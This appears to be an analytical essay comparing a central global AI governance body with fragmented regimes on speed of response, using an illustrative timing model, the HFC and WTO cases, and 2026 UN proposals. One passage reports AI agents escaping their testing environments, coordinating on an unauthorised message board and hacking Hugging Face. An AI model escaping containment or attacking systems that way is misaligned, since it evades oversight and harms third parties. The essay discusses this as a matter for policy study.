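# Whether a centralised AI governance body with foresight could act faster than fragmented regimes

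## What is being compared, and how to measure speed

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to guide how people in different countries build and use AI systems. The work is split among the United Nations, the G7 group of wealthy democracies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), regional bodies, standards organisations and national governments, which have different members and rules. Some scholars and officials would rather put much of it under one global institution. Both sides of that debate make arguments about speed. A central body that studied where AI was heading might act on a problem before separate governments had noticed it, but it might also take so long to set up that those governments would have dealt with the problem first.

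Cihon, Maas and Kemp raised both possibilities in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They wrote just after a first attempt at a central body had run into trouble. Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI in 2018, the United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019, and negotiators then took the idea to the OECD. The three complained that nobody had looked to the history of international agreements for guidance.

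Their paper discusses foresight in a passage on political power. They suggest housing a foresight capacity within AI governance, "to allow for accelerated or even proactive efforts", and add that a central organisation with real authority could make better use of it to inform policy across all the relevant institutions. However, a later passage warns that central institutions take a long time to establish, that technology may outrun them in the meantime, and that they can fail to adapt once they exist. The foresight argument is two sentences long and has no historical case behind it, while the warning about slowness is supported by examples of treaty negotiations measured in months and years. They do not weigh the two arguments against each other.

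They conclude that the outcome depends on how well states design the central body, that a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and that fragmentation would probably persist for the time being. *Fragmentation and the Future*, the journal version of their paper published in December 2020, applies the same trade-offs to the prospect of machines that outperform human workers at every task. They were right that fragmentation would persist. In July 2026, Tanner, Belle and colleagues were still looking for ways to map it, in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*.

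### Centralisation, fragmentation and the regime complex

Cihon and colleagues define centralisation as placing the governance of an issue under the authority of one umbrella body. Their example is trade, most of which falls under the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the WTO's most-favoured-nation principle, a government that cuts its tariff on shoes from one member must generally offer the same cut to all the others.

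Fragmentation means a patchwork of institutions that work on one issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Environmental policy is fragmented across hundreds of agreements that sometimes overlap. For example, the coolant in a household refrigerator can fall under both an ozone treaty and climate agreements, each with its own secretariat and meetings.

Trade governance is more centralised than environmental governance, but even trade is not wholly centralised, and some fragmentation will always remain without a world government. A central AI body could also have a limited scope. Cihon and colleagues mention bodies limited to high-risk military uses, or to the hardware on which developers train large systems, and they take no position on which would be best. Scope matters for any comparison of speed, because a body with one narrow job may be much quicker to found than one responsible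 for all of AI. Cihon and colleagues also note that "decentralisation" sounds like a virtue and "fragmentation" like a defect, although both words can describe the same arrangement.

In international relations, a regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and procedures that states and others follow in some area. Cihon and colleagues use the term "regime complex" for three or more regimes that deal with a common issue, share some members and interact in ways that can cause problems. Email, for example, falls under a regime complex because separate sets of institutions handle its technical standards, cybercrime and users' human rights.

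The political scientists who introduced the term "regime complex" in 2004 had in mind institutions with no clear hierarchy among them. Scholars have since debated whether that belongs in the definition, as Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Maas's later book on AI governance. The debate affects the comparison because, if a lack of hierarchy is part of the definition, a "centralised regime complex" is close to a contradiction. Cihon and colleagues use that phrase for a strong institution among weaker ones, which would inform and coordinate the rest without replacing them all.

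AI already has a regime complex. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists among its parts the UN and its cultural agency UNESCO, the G7, the BRICS group of emerging economies, the Council of Europe, technical standards bodies, the Global Partnership on AI, the national AI safety institutes and the international AI summits. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) start from an inventory of more than a hundred institutions. Klein and Patrick (2024) had predicted "something less elegant" than a single tidy institution.

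### Foresight and the pacing problem

Foresight is organised analysis of future developments, meant to inform decisions now. It includes forecasts, scenarios and horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change). Some official usage is narrower. The OECD's *Strategic foresight* page describes a structured way of exploring several plausible futures and expressly excludes predicting a single one. For example, an engineer who estimates the chance that a river will flood a town next spring is forecasting. A town council that works through a wetter future, a drier one and one with twice as many houses before deciding where to put a school is doing foresight in the OECD's sense. Both can help the council act sooner, because a forecast may show when to start and scenarios can leave it with a plan already prepared.

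Having foresight is also different from using it. Maharjan (2026), in a policy brief for the UN's economic and social department, finds that most governments' foresight work remains disconnected from their planning and policymaking. Cihon and colleagues claim that a central body could do more with what it foresaw, without assuming that it would foresee more than anyone else.

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. The legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) illustrated it with the time popular services took to reach 100 million users: four and a half years for Facebook, two and a half for Instagram, and two months for ChatGPT. A parliament that needs two years to pass a law, and starts when the service launches, could have finished before Facebook reached that mark but about 22 months after ChatGPT did.

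A rule can also arrive on time and then become outdated. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects examples of both late and outdated rules. Andrew Askland's introduction to the volume describes privacy rules written for information technology that has changed by the time they apply. In another example, the US Congress wrote clean-air requirements around the ozone standard of the day and made no allowance for a new one. Anticipating a change required no special foresight, because the same statute obliged the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating the standard.

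Rules written earlier can become outdated sooner, because their drafters know less. A commentary on the legal site Lawfare makes this criticism of AI rules that apply above a preset amount of computing power. Speed is therefore one of several tests of a governance arrangement, and a fast arrangement can still produce a bad rule.

### Timing a response

To compare speeds, one needs a starting point and an agreed definition of finishing. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024), an article in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, separately times three stages of an organisation's response: recognising a crisis, deciding on measures and implementing them. The article demonstrates this model on the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. According to *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, that outbreak was declared an international emergency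 five months after it met the legal criteria.

The model also adjusts for how precise and how binding a measure is. Without that adjustment, the organisation with the vaguest measures would usually rank as the fastest. Twenty governments can agree in a weekend that AI should be safe, but they might need years to agree that each will inspect a defined class of systems before release and penalise firms that refuse. It would be odd to call them slower for reaching the more demanding agreement. The adjustment matters a good deal for AI because international measures so far are, in Chesterman's words, "overwhelmingly non-binding".

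Splitting a response into stages helps show what foresight could change. Foresight moves recognition earlier, but it can shorten the debate over what to do, or the implementation of a decision, only if somebody uses the extra time to prepare. A crisis model also assumes that the crisis has begun, whereas the point of foresight is to start before then. The simplest fix is to measure delay from the day the problem arrives and allow negative values, so a rule that takes effect six months before the first harm has a delay of minus six months.

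The three stages together make up an institution's operating time. A body that exists only as a proposal also needs founding time, which runs from the proposal until the day it can act. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Separate regimes may need founding time too, since a country may want a new AI agency. But legislatures, courts and product-safety regulators already exist, and they can often act while the bill to create the new agency is still pending.

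### Two meanings of "faster"

Suppose one government regulates a dangerous product after six months and the last of its neighbours follows after nine years. Whether this response was fast depends on the problem. Speed can be measured by first-action time, which is the time until any one jurisdiction acts, or by full-coverage time, which is the time until every jurisdiction that matters for the problem has acted.

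Some problems need only the first. Traffic law in many countries makes it an offence to leave a car unattended, and Chesterman points out that this has to change before driverless cars can use the roads. Any country can make that change for its own roads without waiting for a treaty or for its neighbours to act.

A ban on building AI systems that could escape human control needs a different measure of speed. Chesterman counts the absence of such red lines as the main gap in global AI governance. If nine countries forbid the work and a tenth allows it, a developer can move to the tenth, and a system that escaped there would endanger the other nine as well. First-action time is therefore almost useless as a measure of safety here, and the relevant time is how long the slowest jurisdiction where someone could build such a system takes to ban it.

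Existing AI agreements are far from universal. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred were party to none.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. They describe no real institution, and their use is to show which quantities matter.

In a simple model, ten regimes are each responsible for one jurisdiction. When a problem arises, each regime responds after a random delay that averages 3 years. The delays are independent and exponentially distributed, so a regime that has not yet acted has about a 28% chance of acting in the coming year, however long it has already waited.

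When all ten regimes are undecided, the average wait for the first to act is a tenth of one regime's three-year average, or 0.3 years. With nine left, the next wait averages 3/9 of a year, then 3/8, and so on. The first five waits add up to about 1.9 years, and all ten add up to 3 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1), or about 8.8 years. About a third of that total is the wait for the last regime after the other nine have acted.

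Suppose a central body's decisions take effect in all ten jurisdictions at once. It needs 4 years to found and 2 to decide, so it acts after 6 years, or after 2 if it already exists. In either case, on average, it acts well after the first of the ten regimes but before the last. Because the regimes' delays are random, all ten would still finish within the 6 years a new body needs in roughly one case in four.

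Foresight here means a warning 2 years before the problem arrives. If only the central body has the warning, its times fall by 2 years and the others stay the same. If everyone has it and starts work immediately, all the times fall by 2 years.

| Average time from the arrival of the problem, in years (illustrative) | No warning | 2-year warning, central body only | 2-year warning, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
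| First of ten separate regimes acts | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.7 |
| Fifth acts | 1.9 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Last acts | 8.8 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Central body that already exists | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Central body still to be founded | 6 | 4 | 4 |

A central body beats the quickest separate regime in only one case, shown in the middle column, where it already exists and acts on a warning that the others lack or ignore. When everyone uses the warning, the gaps between the rows are the same as with no warning. Shared foresight is still worth having because it speeds up the response worldwide, but it gives the central body no advantage over the other regimes. A central body that published its analyses would lose its information advantage, and could stay ahead only by using them better than the others did.

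The 4-year figure at the bottom of that column is harder to interpret. The body could not have studied the future before it existed, so someone else must have given the warning that led states to start founding it. Those states could have started work on their own laws the same day.

The central body would also lose its lead on full coverage if founding took more than about 6.8 years, because it would then need 2 years to decide, and the last separate regime would have acted after 8.8 years. The Kyoto Protocol took 11 years, which included agreeing on emission targets. That makes it more comparable to the central body's 6-year total than to its 4 years of founding, but it is still longer than the separate regimes' 8.8 years.

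The assumption that a central decision takes effect everywhere at once is also generous, because international bodies mostly depend on their members to implement what they decide. If each of the ten members does so after a further random delay averaging only 1 year, the last finishes about 2.9 years after the decision. A newly founded body then reaches full coverage after about 8.9 years, no better than the separate regimes. A body that already existed would take about 4.9 years, which is still clearly faster. At least in this example, speed depends more on whether the institution exists when the problem arrives than on whether it is central.

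The comparison also depends on how many jurisdictions count as "every jurisdiction that matters". Cihon and colleagues observe that the supply of computing power and machine-learning expertise is highly concentrated. If only three of the ten regimes had developers able to cause the problem, the last of those three would act after 5.5 years on average, sooner than a central body that states still had to found.

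### When states copy each other, or wait

Real governments watch one another, so their delays are not independent. For example, a government that can copy a neighbour's definitions and learn from its mistakes has less to work out for itself. International regimes also copy one another. Cihon and colleagues recount that the negotiators at Kyoto adopted the targets and timetables of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which in turn drew on an earlier convention on air pollution. Copying doesn't shorten first-action time, since there is nobody to copy yet, but it does shorten the wait for later governments. If the first regime's action doubles the pace of the remaining nine, the last of them acts after about 4.5 years on average instead of 8.8, which is sooner than the central body that needs 6.

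Waiting for rivals, by contrast, slows regimes down. Chesterman writes that regulators who act too quickly may hold back innovation or drive it to more permissive places, and gives the example of the United States falling behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001. A government has a reason to delay if it expects to gain the business its neighbour has just driven away. If the first regime's action halves the pace of the other nine, the last acts after about 17 years. If every government expects this and prefers not to be first, first-action time also increases.

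Whether countries mostly copy each other's rules or wait for others to act probably depends on the problem. They are likely to copy a rule that mainly protects the people of the country adopting it, such as a car safety standard. Waiting is more likely when the country that acts bears the burden and everyone shares the benefit. This is true of a ban on uncontrollable AI, which also works only if it covers every country.

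## The case that a central body with foresight would act sooner

One way to stop governments from waiting for each other is to have a single body decide for all of them on the same day. The 2020 paper by Cihon and colleagues and later proposals by others provide enough material to make the full argument that foresight would make such a body faster.

### From a forecast to a rule

The argument starts with staff, because machine-learning experts are in high demand. Cihon and colleagues point out that every organisation in a fragmented system has to hire its own. If thirty agencies employ two specialists each, most will have nobody who understands both biological weapons and the training of large models. A single body with sixty specialists could cover both subjects and many others. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports a related worry from Tony Oweke,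 a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, that the leading AI companies have more expertise than the governments and international bodies meant to keep them in check.

Good staff also need information that the public doesn't have. A developer knows months ahead that it will train a larger model, and which of its safety tests went wrong. If every developer had to report such things to one body, its staff could notice a pattern that no single company or country could see. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

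With staff and information, the body can forecast a problem, but it also needs the authority to turn that forecast into a rule that applies to all its members. Without that authority, somebody has to take the warning to each forum and reopen negotiations there.

In July 2026 a swarm of autonomous AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts the episode from a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI. As a hypothetical, suppose three developers had each seen a minor escape that spring and reported it to a central body. Its staff might have put the reports together in April, predicted a larger escape, and required every developer to isolate such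 tests better by June. Without the body, each developer would have known only about its own escape, and anyone who still spotted the pattern would have had to persuade American, European and Chinese regulators separately.

Staff and information let a body recognise a problem sooner, and authority lets it decide faster. A body could easily have staff and information but lack authority, in which case it could see problems early but not act on them. The argument also assumes that developers report honestly, that the forecast is roughly right, and that members carry out what the body decides.

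### Where the foresight claim comes from

Cihon and colleagues cite Eleonore Pauwels's *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks* (United Nations University, 2019) on the benefits of housing foresight within AI governance. The report covers AI convergence, Pauwels's term for the merging of AI with other technologies, and what it means for the UN's work on preventing conflict. It presents scenarios of emerging risks and opportunities, sets out principles for responsible innovation, and recommends that the UN house a foresight capacity.

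Pauwels proposes a Global Foresight Observatory, in which a strategic foresight team within the UN would convene public and private organisations. They would all apply the same method, and the resulting scenarios would help the UN develop strategies for prevention. The team would be central, but the plan is to share the capacity for foresight across the communities involved. An article that the United Nations (2018) published two weeks before the report likewise called for "inclusive foresight and normative guidance" on AI.

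Pauwels's proposal supports Cihon and colleagues' claim that foresight would allow earlier action. They cite no source for their further claim that a central and empowered organisation would make better use of foresight. That claim is their own inference, and any comparison with separate regimes depends mostly on it.

The political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal led a large project on the design of international institutions, published in 2001. Cihon and colleagues also cite this work, for an association between somewhat more centralised regimes and uncertainty about technology and about what states want. AI involves a lot of both kinds of uncertainty, so on this account one would expect states to centralise its governance.

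This support is weaker than it looks. An association between uncertainty and centralisation shows what states tend to build when they are unsure, but it doesn't show that they acted any sooner afterwards. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal also use "centralisation" broadly, for any arrangement in which a single entity performs important tasks, including collecting and circulating information. A small office that published an annual report on AI risks would count, even if it had no power to give orders.

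### Hydrofluorocarbons

The best historical case in Cihon and colleagues' paper concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. HFCs do the same jobs without harming ozone, so the protocol encouraged them as substitutes. But they are also potent greenhouse gases, so one part of environmental governance was promoting something that another part needed to reduce.

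Nobody had the job of settling the conflict. Cihon and colleagues explain that no rule requires overlaps between environmental treaties to be referred to the UN Environment Programme. They blame this lack of central authority for turf wars, wasted effort and contradictory policies. The parties to the Montreal Protocol eventually dealt with HFCs themselves through the Kigali Amendment, which gives countries a long time to cut their use of the chemicals. Cihon and colleagues date the amendment to 2015, but governments adopted it in October 2016, twenty-nine years after the original protocol.

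Twenty-nine years is an overestimate of the time a central body could have saved. A fairer starting point is 1997, when the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol put HFCs on their list of greenhouse gases to limit. By then governments clearly had the information. If one organisation had been responsible for both ozone and climate, and had noticed and resolved the contradiction that year, it could have acted about nineteen years earlier than the parties did.

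It is much less certain that a central body would have done so. The chemicals that HFCs replaced also trap heat, many of them more strongly, so even a central body with perfect foresight might still have approved HFCs as a temporary substitute. Governments that wanted to keep using HFCs would also have had seats in that body and could have argued for delay. A specialised regime, the Montreal Protocol, finally solved the problem. It has an unusually quick procedure for tightening limits on gases it already covers, but adding HFCs required a full amendment.

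Still, the case helps separate information from authority. For most of the period, the governments involved knew that HFCs warmed the climate, so a better forecasting office would have told them little new. They had neither a body that could overrule one treaty in favour of another nor enough agreement to do it themselves.

### The World Trade Organization's influence on other treaties

The WTO shows how far the influence of a strong umbrella body can reach, whereas HFCs show what can happen without one. Cihon and colleagues report that environmental negotiators have avoided discussing or using trade measures because they feared a clash with WTO rules, an effect known as "chilling". According to Cihon and colleagues, neither this effect nor such powerful common trade rules existed before states established the WTO.

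Negotiators in another field looked at the WTO's rules and adjusted their own drafts in advance, so the WTO didn't have to do anything. A central AI body might speed up rule-making in the same way. If it required developers to test every model above a certain capability before release, negotiators of the next agreement on medical devices or aviation could adopt the test and avoid months of argument over what "safe" means.

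But the chill that Cihon and colleagues describe weakened environmental treaties. For example, negotiators who leave out restrictions on imports from countries that ignore a treaty's rules, for fear of the WTO, give up a way of making the treaty work. Similarly, countries that wanted to ban a dangerous kind of AI research might drop the idea if a central body had already declared the research acceptable under supervision. The WTO case is good evidence that a central body can shape the rules of other regimes without separate negotiations, but it gives little reason to think those regimes will then deal with a new danger sooner, and it doesn't involve foresight.

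### What current proposals would let a central body do

More specific plans have appeared since Cihon and colleagues wrote, and they differ a good deal in what the body would know in advance and what it could decide.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Each country would first regulate its own developers, requiring them to notify the government before any very large training run, and later to submit a risk assessment and perhaps obtain approval. The international agency would harmonise these national systems, monitor countries' compliance with its safeguards, promote research and help share AI's benefits.

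Most of the foresight in this plan comes from notification. The most capable systems take months to train, so a regulator that is told about a run beforehand has at least that long to prepare. To catch developers who don't report their runs, Belfield suggests that auditors receive anonymised reports of how the largest data centres use their chips. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use, but nothing about what it was computing.

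A second agreement would give the agency authority by barring countries from importing advanced AI chips unless it had certified their regulatory systems. This is plausible because so few companies matter. Belfield estimates that governance could concentrate on the five to ten largest AI companies, and notes that many steps of the chip supply chain involve only one to three firms, whereas each type of export-controlled nuclear-related equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The case assumes that progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of computing power. Belfield acknowledges that major algorithmic improvements, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it.

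A few months of warning gives a central body little time to act. In the illustrative model of ten regimes, the existing central body needed two years to decide, so six months' notice would still have left it a year and a half late. An agency of this kind would have to apply rules its members had already agreed, such as a standing power to stop a training run that failed its risk assessment, because it could not negotiate a new rule for every warning. Belfield also expects that building these institutions may take years or decades, as it did for nuclear energy.

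*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) makes a related proposal for an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave each government to supervise its own companies. Members could then refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised hardware. The plan would mainly shorten full-coverage time, because a government that delayed would lose trade for as long as it waited. It relies less on foresight, since the organisation would assess a country's present oversight rather than try to predict the next dangerous capability.

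Treaty proposals would forbid more. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 that would cap the computing power used to train any one system and commit its parties to negotiate an agency to enforce the cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends compulsory audits above a computing threshold, with a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Such a network would have much of the authority that the foresight argument requires, without a new agency.

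#### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including the loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, convened it. The speakers included the heads of three AI companies and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

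Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detail on what Bengio and the AI company leaders asked for. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards to measure capabilities and assess risks, rapid incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share newly discovered vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify that states keep their commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their AI agents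 did.

Most of these proposals are for sharing information, and none would create an umbrella agency with power over other institutions. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio also called for licensing frontier AI. Licensing requires authority, but national governments could issue the licences, as they do for nuclear power plants. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Altman told the Council the most important decisions must be shaped by "governments accountable to the people they serve".

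The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, supported a more central approach, saying that the United Kingdom would use its leadership of the G20 in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any new global governance structure that would constrain AI development. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against blocs that force other countries to take sides, and said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology.

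#### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

Two months later, in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked UN member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The framework would have independent oversight and include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries would also get help putting it into practice.

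In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres also puts the request more weakly, asking states to "begin discussions" on the framework. States could easily start talking within a year and still be talking five years later, with no body founded. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so he will not be there to press them. An AFP report in The Express Tribune describes international regulation of AI as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

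A framework also falls short of a central body. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the framework should have "credible and independent oversight", and compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where regulators hold manufacturers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He did not say who would have the power to stop a developer. If the overseers could only evaluate models and publish the results, the world would get better warnings, but each government would still decide how to respond.

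### If everyone has the forecast

The main objection to the foresight argument is that a forecast can be shared. Pauwels designed the observatory for sharing. Guterres told the Council that the UN's scientific panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, told Stokel-Walker that international action may be achievable on detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them, so that each country need not build its own system. The Center on International Cooperation notes that even the United States and China have a narrow deal on AI incidents. None of this requires a body with authority over the others, and separate regimes that receive the warning can all start work at once.

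A company may be willing to describe a serious flaw to one trusted office but not to thirty regulators, any of which might leak it to a competitor or an attacker. A central body would then have an advantage over those regulators even if it published its conclusions, because the details would matter. But this works only if the company trusts the central body more than its own government. An American developer might well prefer to tell an American agency rather than an office whose staff included Chinese officials.

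The better reply is that separate regimes lack authority, and more information won't give it to them. A town that learns of a coming flood can raise its own walls, but it cannot order the town upstream to empty a reservoir. Cihon and colleagues, for example, describe the UN's Internet Governance Forum as a place where participants discuss problems that cut across many fields. The forum has no mandate to consolidate principles, let alone negotiate new agreements, so a warning raised there has to go to another body before anyone can act on it.

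Governments have plenty of power at home, so the missing authority is over developers in other countries. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a foreign company's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of sale. Barbados could demand that without any global body. But it could not make a developer in California or Beijing test a model differently, and a kill switch would be of little use against a system that had already escaped.

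The illustrative model shows how authority and foresight work together. Each of the ten regimes takes three years on average. If all ten receive a warning two years ahead and start immediately, each has about a 49% chance (1 − e^(−2/3)) of finishing before the problem arrives. The chance that all ten finish in time is 0.49 to the tenth power, which is less than one in a thousand. The existing central body would, as before, finish on the day the problem arrives.

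To have an even chance of full coverage by the day the problem arrives, *n* separate regimes need a warning of length *t*, where (1 − e^(−t/3))^n equals one half.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Warning needed, in years |
|---|---|
| Ten separate regimes | 8.1 |
| Three separate regimes | 4.7 |
| Existing central body, decision takes effect at once | 2.0 |
| Existing central body, ten members each implement after a delay averaging 1 year | 4.7 |
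| Central body still to be founded, with the same delays among members | 8.7 |

This argument seems stronger than the one Cihon and colleagues made. The central body needs less warning, which is valuable if AI forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach. A public forecast reaching only three years ahead would be enough for the body in the third row, but ten separate regimes would almost certainly not all finish in time.

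However, the central body loses this advantage if states still have to found it, or if only three jurisdictions matter and it has to wait for ten members to implement its decision. The advantage comes entirely from the body's authority, because every regime has the same forecast.

What governments do after they all receive the same warning can show whether a lack of information or a lack of authority delays action. The scientific panel's brief on the July breakout is a good test because it gave every government the same account. If most of the countries that host leading developers soon tighten their rules on testing AI agents, then they lacked information, and a shared observatory would do nearly as well as a central regulator. If they accept the findings and still do nothing, they lacked something other than information. The response to HFCs in the years after 1997 fits the second pattern.

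A government may do nothing because it lacks authority over its rivals or because it does not want the rule. Its stated reasons can help show which. Some governments say they would restrict their developers if others did the same, and a body that bound everyone at once could give them what they want. Others object to the restriction whatever their rivals do. Kratsios's statement to the Security Council seems to express the second view, and a government that held it would probably not give a central body the power to act on forecasts.

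## The case that many separate regimes act sooner

Supporters of separate regimes expect action on AI to come sooner if the governments that are ready go first. A government that would refuse to take orders from a global AI body may still reach a quick agreement with a few allies. They think a central body would hold all its members to the pace of the most reluctant one.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that AI developments are so hard to forecast that governance has to be agile rather than rely on foresight. A central body's ability to act on a two-year warning is no use if nobody can give the warning. Many institutions would then be better, because some of them could respond within months of a new problem appearing.

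### Small groups and informal agreements

How quickly an institution takes up a new problem depends largely on how formal it is and how like-minded its members are, according to *How Informality Can Address Emerging Issues* (Morin, Dobson and colleagues, 2019). A formal organisation has a founding treaty or charter, official members and a permanent staff, while an informal one lacks some or all of these. Members are like-minded if they share a general outlook, or at least have similar views on the subject at hand.

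| Examples from Morin and colleagues | Diverse members | Like-minded members |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | UN, International Labour Organization, Paris Agreement | NATO, OECD, European Union |
| Informal | G20, Trilateral Summit | G7, Concert of Europe |

Morin and colleagues expect informal, like-minded groups such as the G7 to act quickest. An organisation founded to regulate telephones may need its members to change its mandate before it can turn to AI, whereas the G7's leaders can discuss whatever worries them. A small group also needs fewer governments to agree. Suppose a proposal requires everyone's consent and each government independently has a 99% chance of giving it. All seven members of a small group will then agree about 93% of the time, but all 193 members of the UN will agree only about 14% of the time. Like-mindedness matters too, because if each government's chance of consenting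 falls to 90%, even the group of seven will fail more than half the time.

Informal groups also skip ratification. After signing a treaty, many governments need their parliaments' approval, and the treaty usually binds nobody until a minimum number have ratified it. A G7 declaration needs neither step. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick give this as one of their reasons for expecting a regime complex. They think treaties will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, so progress will have to start with non-binding agreements. They also say narrow coalitions can sometimes "move with greater dispatch" than bodies with wider membership.

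An ad hoc coalition takes even less to set up. The political scientist Yf Reykers and colleagues define it as an autonomous arrangement set up at short notice, for a specific task and a limited time. In January 2009, for example, about two dozen countries formed a contact group to coordinate action against pirates off Somalia. Such coalitions have multiplied while UN peacekeeping has declined. But they tend to form after a problem has started, so they rarely have anyone whose job is to anticipate problems.

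#### The G7's record

Morin and colleagues cite three successes, of which the end of the Cold War best supports their argument. Like almost every other institution, the G7 failed to predict it. But at its Paris summit in July 1989, almost four months before the Berlin Wall fell, the G7 created a group of twenty-four countries to channel aid to Eastern Europe.

The second case is Kosovo. In 1999 the foreign ministers of the G8 (the G7 plus Russia) negotiated the terms on which Yugoslav forces would withdraw and drafted the related UN resolution. Russia disagreed with the other members about the war, so the case is better evidence for small groups that include the countries whose consent matters than for small groups of like-minded countries.

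The third is global health. The G8 took up infectious diseases at its Okinawa summit in 2000, which led to the creation of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Morin and colleagues call this a rapid response, but it was rapid only when measured from the time the disease reached the leaders' agenda, since doctors first described AIDS in 1981.

Three successes from forty-four summits don't show how often the G7 is fast, and Morin and colleagues acknowledge that it keeps taking up trade and climate change without success. They also see the G7 mostly as a way to start work that a formal body often has to take over, as the Global Fund did. A fair comparison with a central body would include the time this second step takes.

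Kerry and colleagues find the same pattern in AI. Japan raised AI at the G7 in 2016, before most national governments had taken it up. The G7 passed the work to the OECD, which adopted AI principles in 2019. The G20 then drew on those principles. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Japan used its G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Forty-nine governments outside the G7 had joined a group supporting it by early 2025.

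Kerry and colleagues describe a six-month response to ChatGPT that produced the Hiroshima process, voluntary commitments by companies to the White House, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. The Hiroshima process began in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, but the declaration came in November, eleven months after the release. That is still quick for international diplomacy. All three were voluntary, though, so it would be unfair to compare their timing directly with that of a body that could stop a training run.

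Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) report in *Global AI governance* that even the G7, a small and like-minded group, agreed only on high-level measures because its members disagreed about which kinds of international instrument to develop.

### Many attempts at once

If each of ten forums independently has a 10% chance of agreeing on a measure within a year, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will. The others can then learn from what it did. This is the main attraction of polycentric governance, in which many formally independent centres of decision take each other into account.

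The political economist Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, traces the idea to research on American cities. In the 1950s many scholars thought that a metropolitan area with dozens of small governments must be chaotic. Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods, and never found a large one that outperformed the smaller ones in direct services to residents. Departments also rarely duplicated each other's work. This is good evidence that many authorities need not cause chaos. But the research measured the quality and cost of services rather than speed, and one town's police can patrol its streets without help from the next town.

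Ostrom then applied the idea to climate change, where towns do depend on each other. The standard theory of collective action predicts that nobody will cut emissions until an outside authority forces everyone to. Ostrom pointed out that many people had already acted. By 2010 the mayors of 1,026 American cities had promised to cut emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels, ten states had started a joint carbon market for power stations, and a European trading scheme covered about 12,000 industrial plants. In Ostrom's view, "doing nothing until a global treaty is negotiated maximizes the risk" for everyone.

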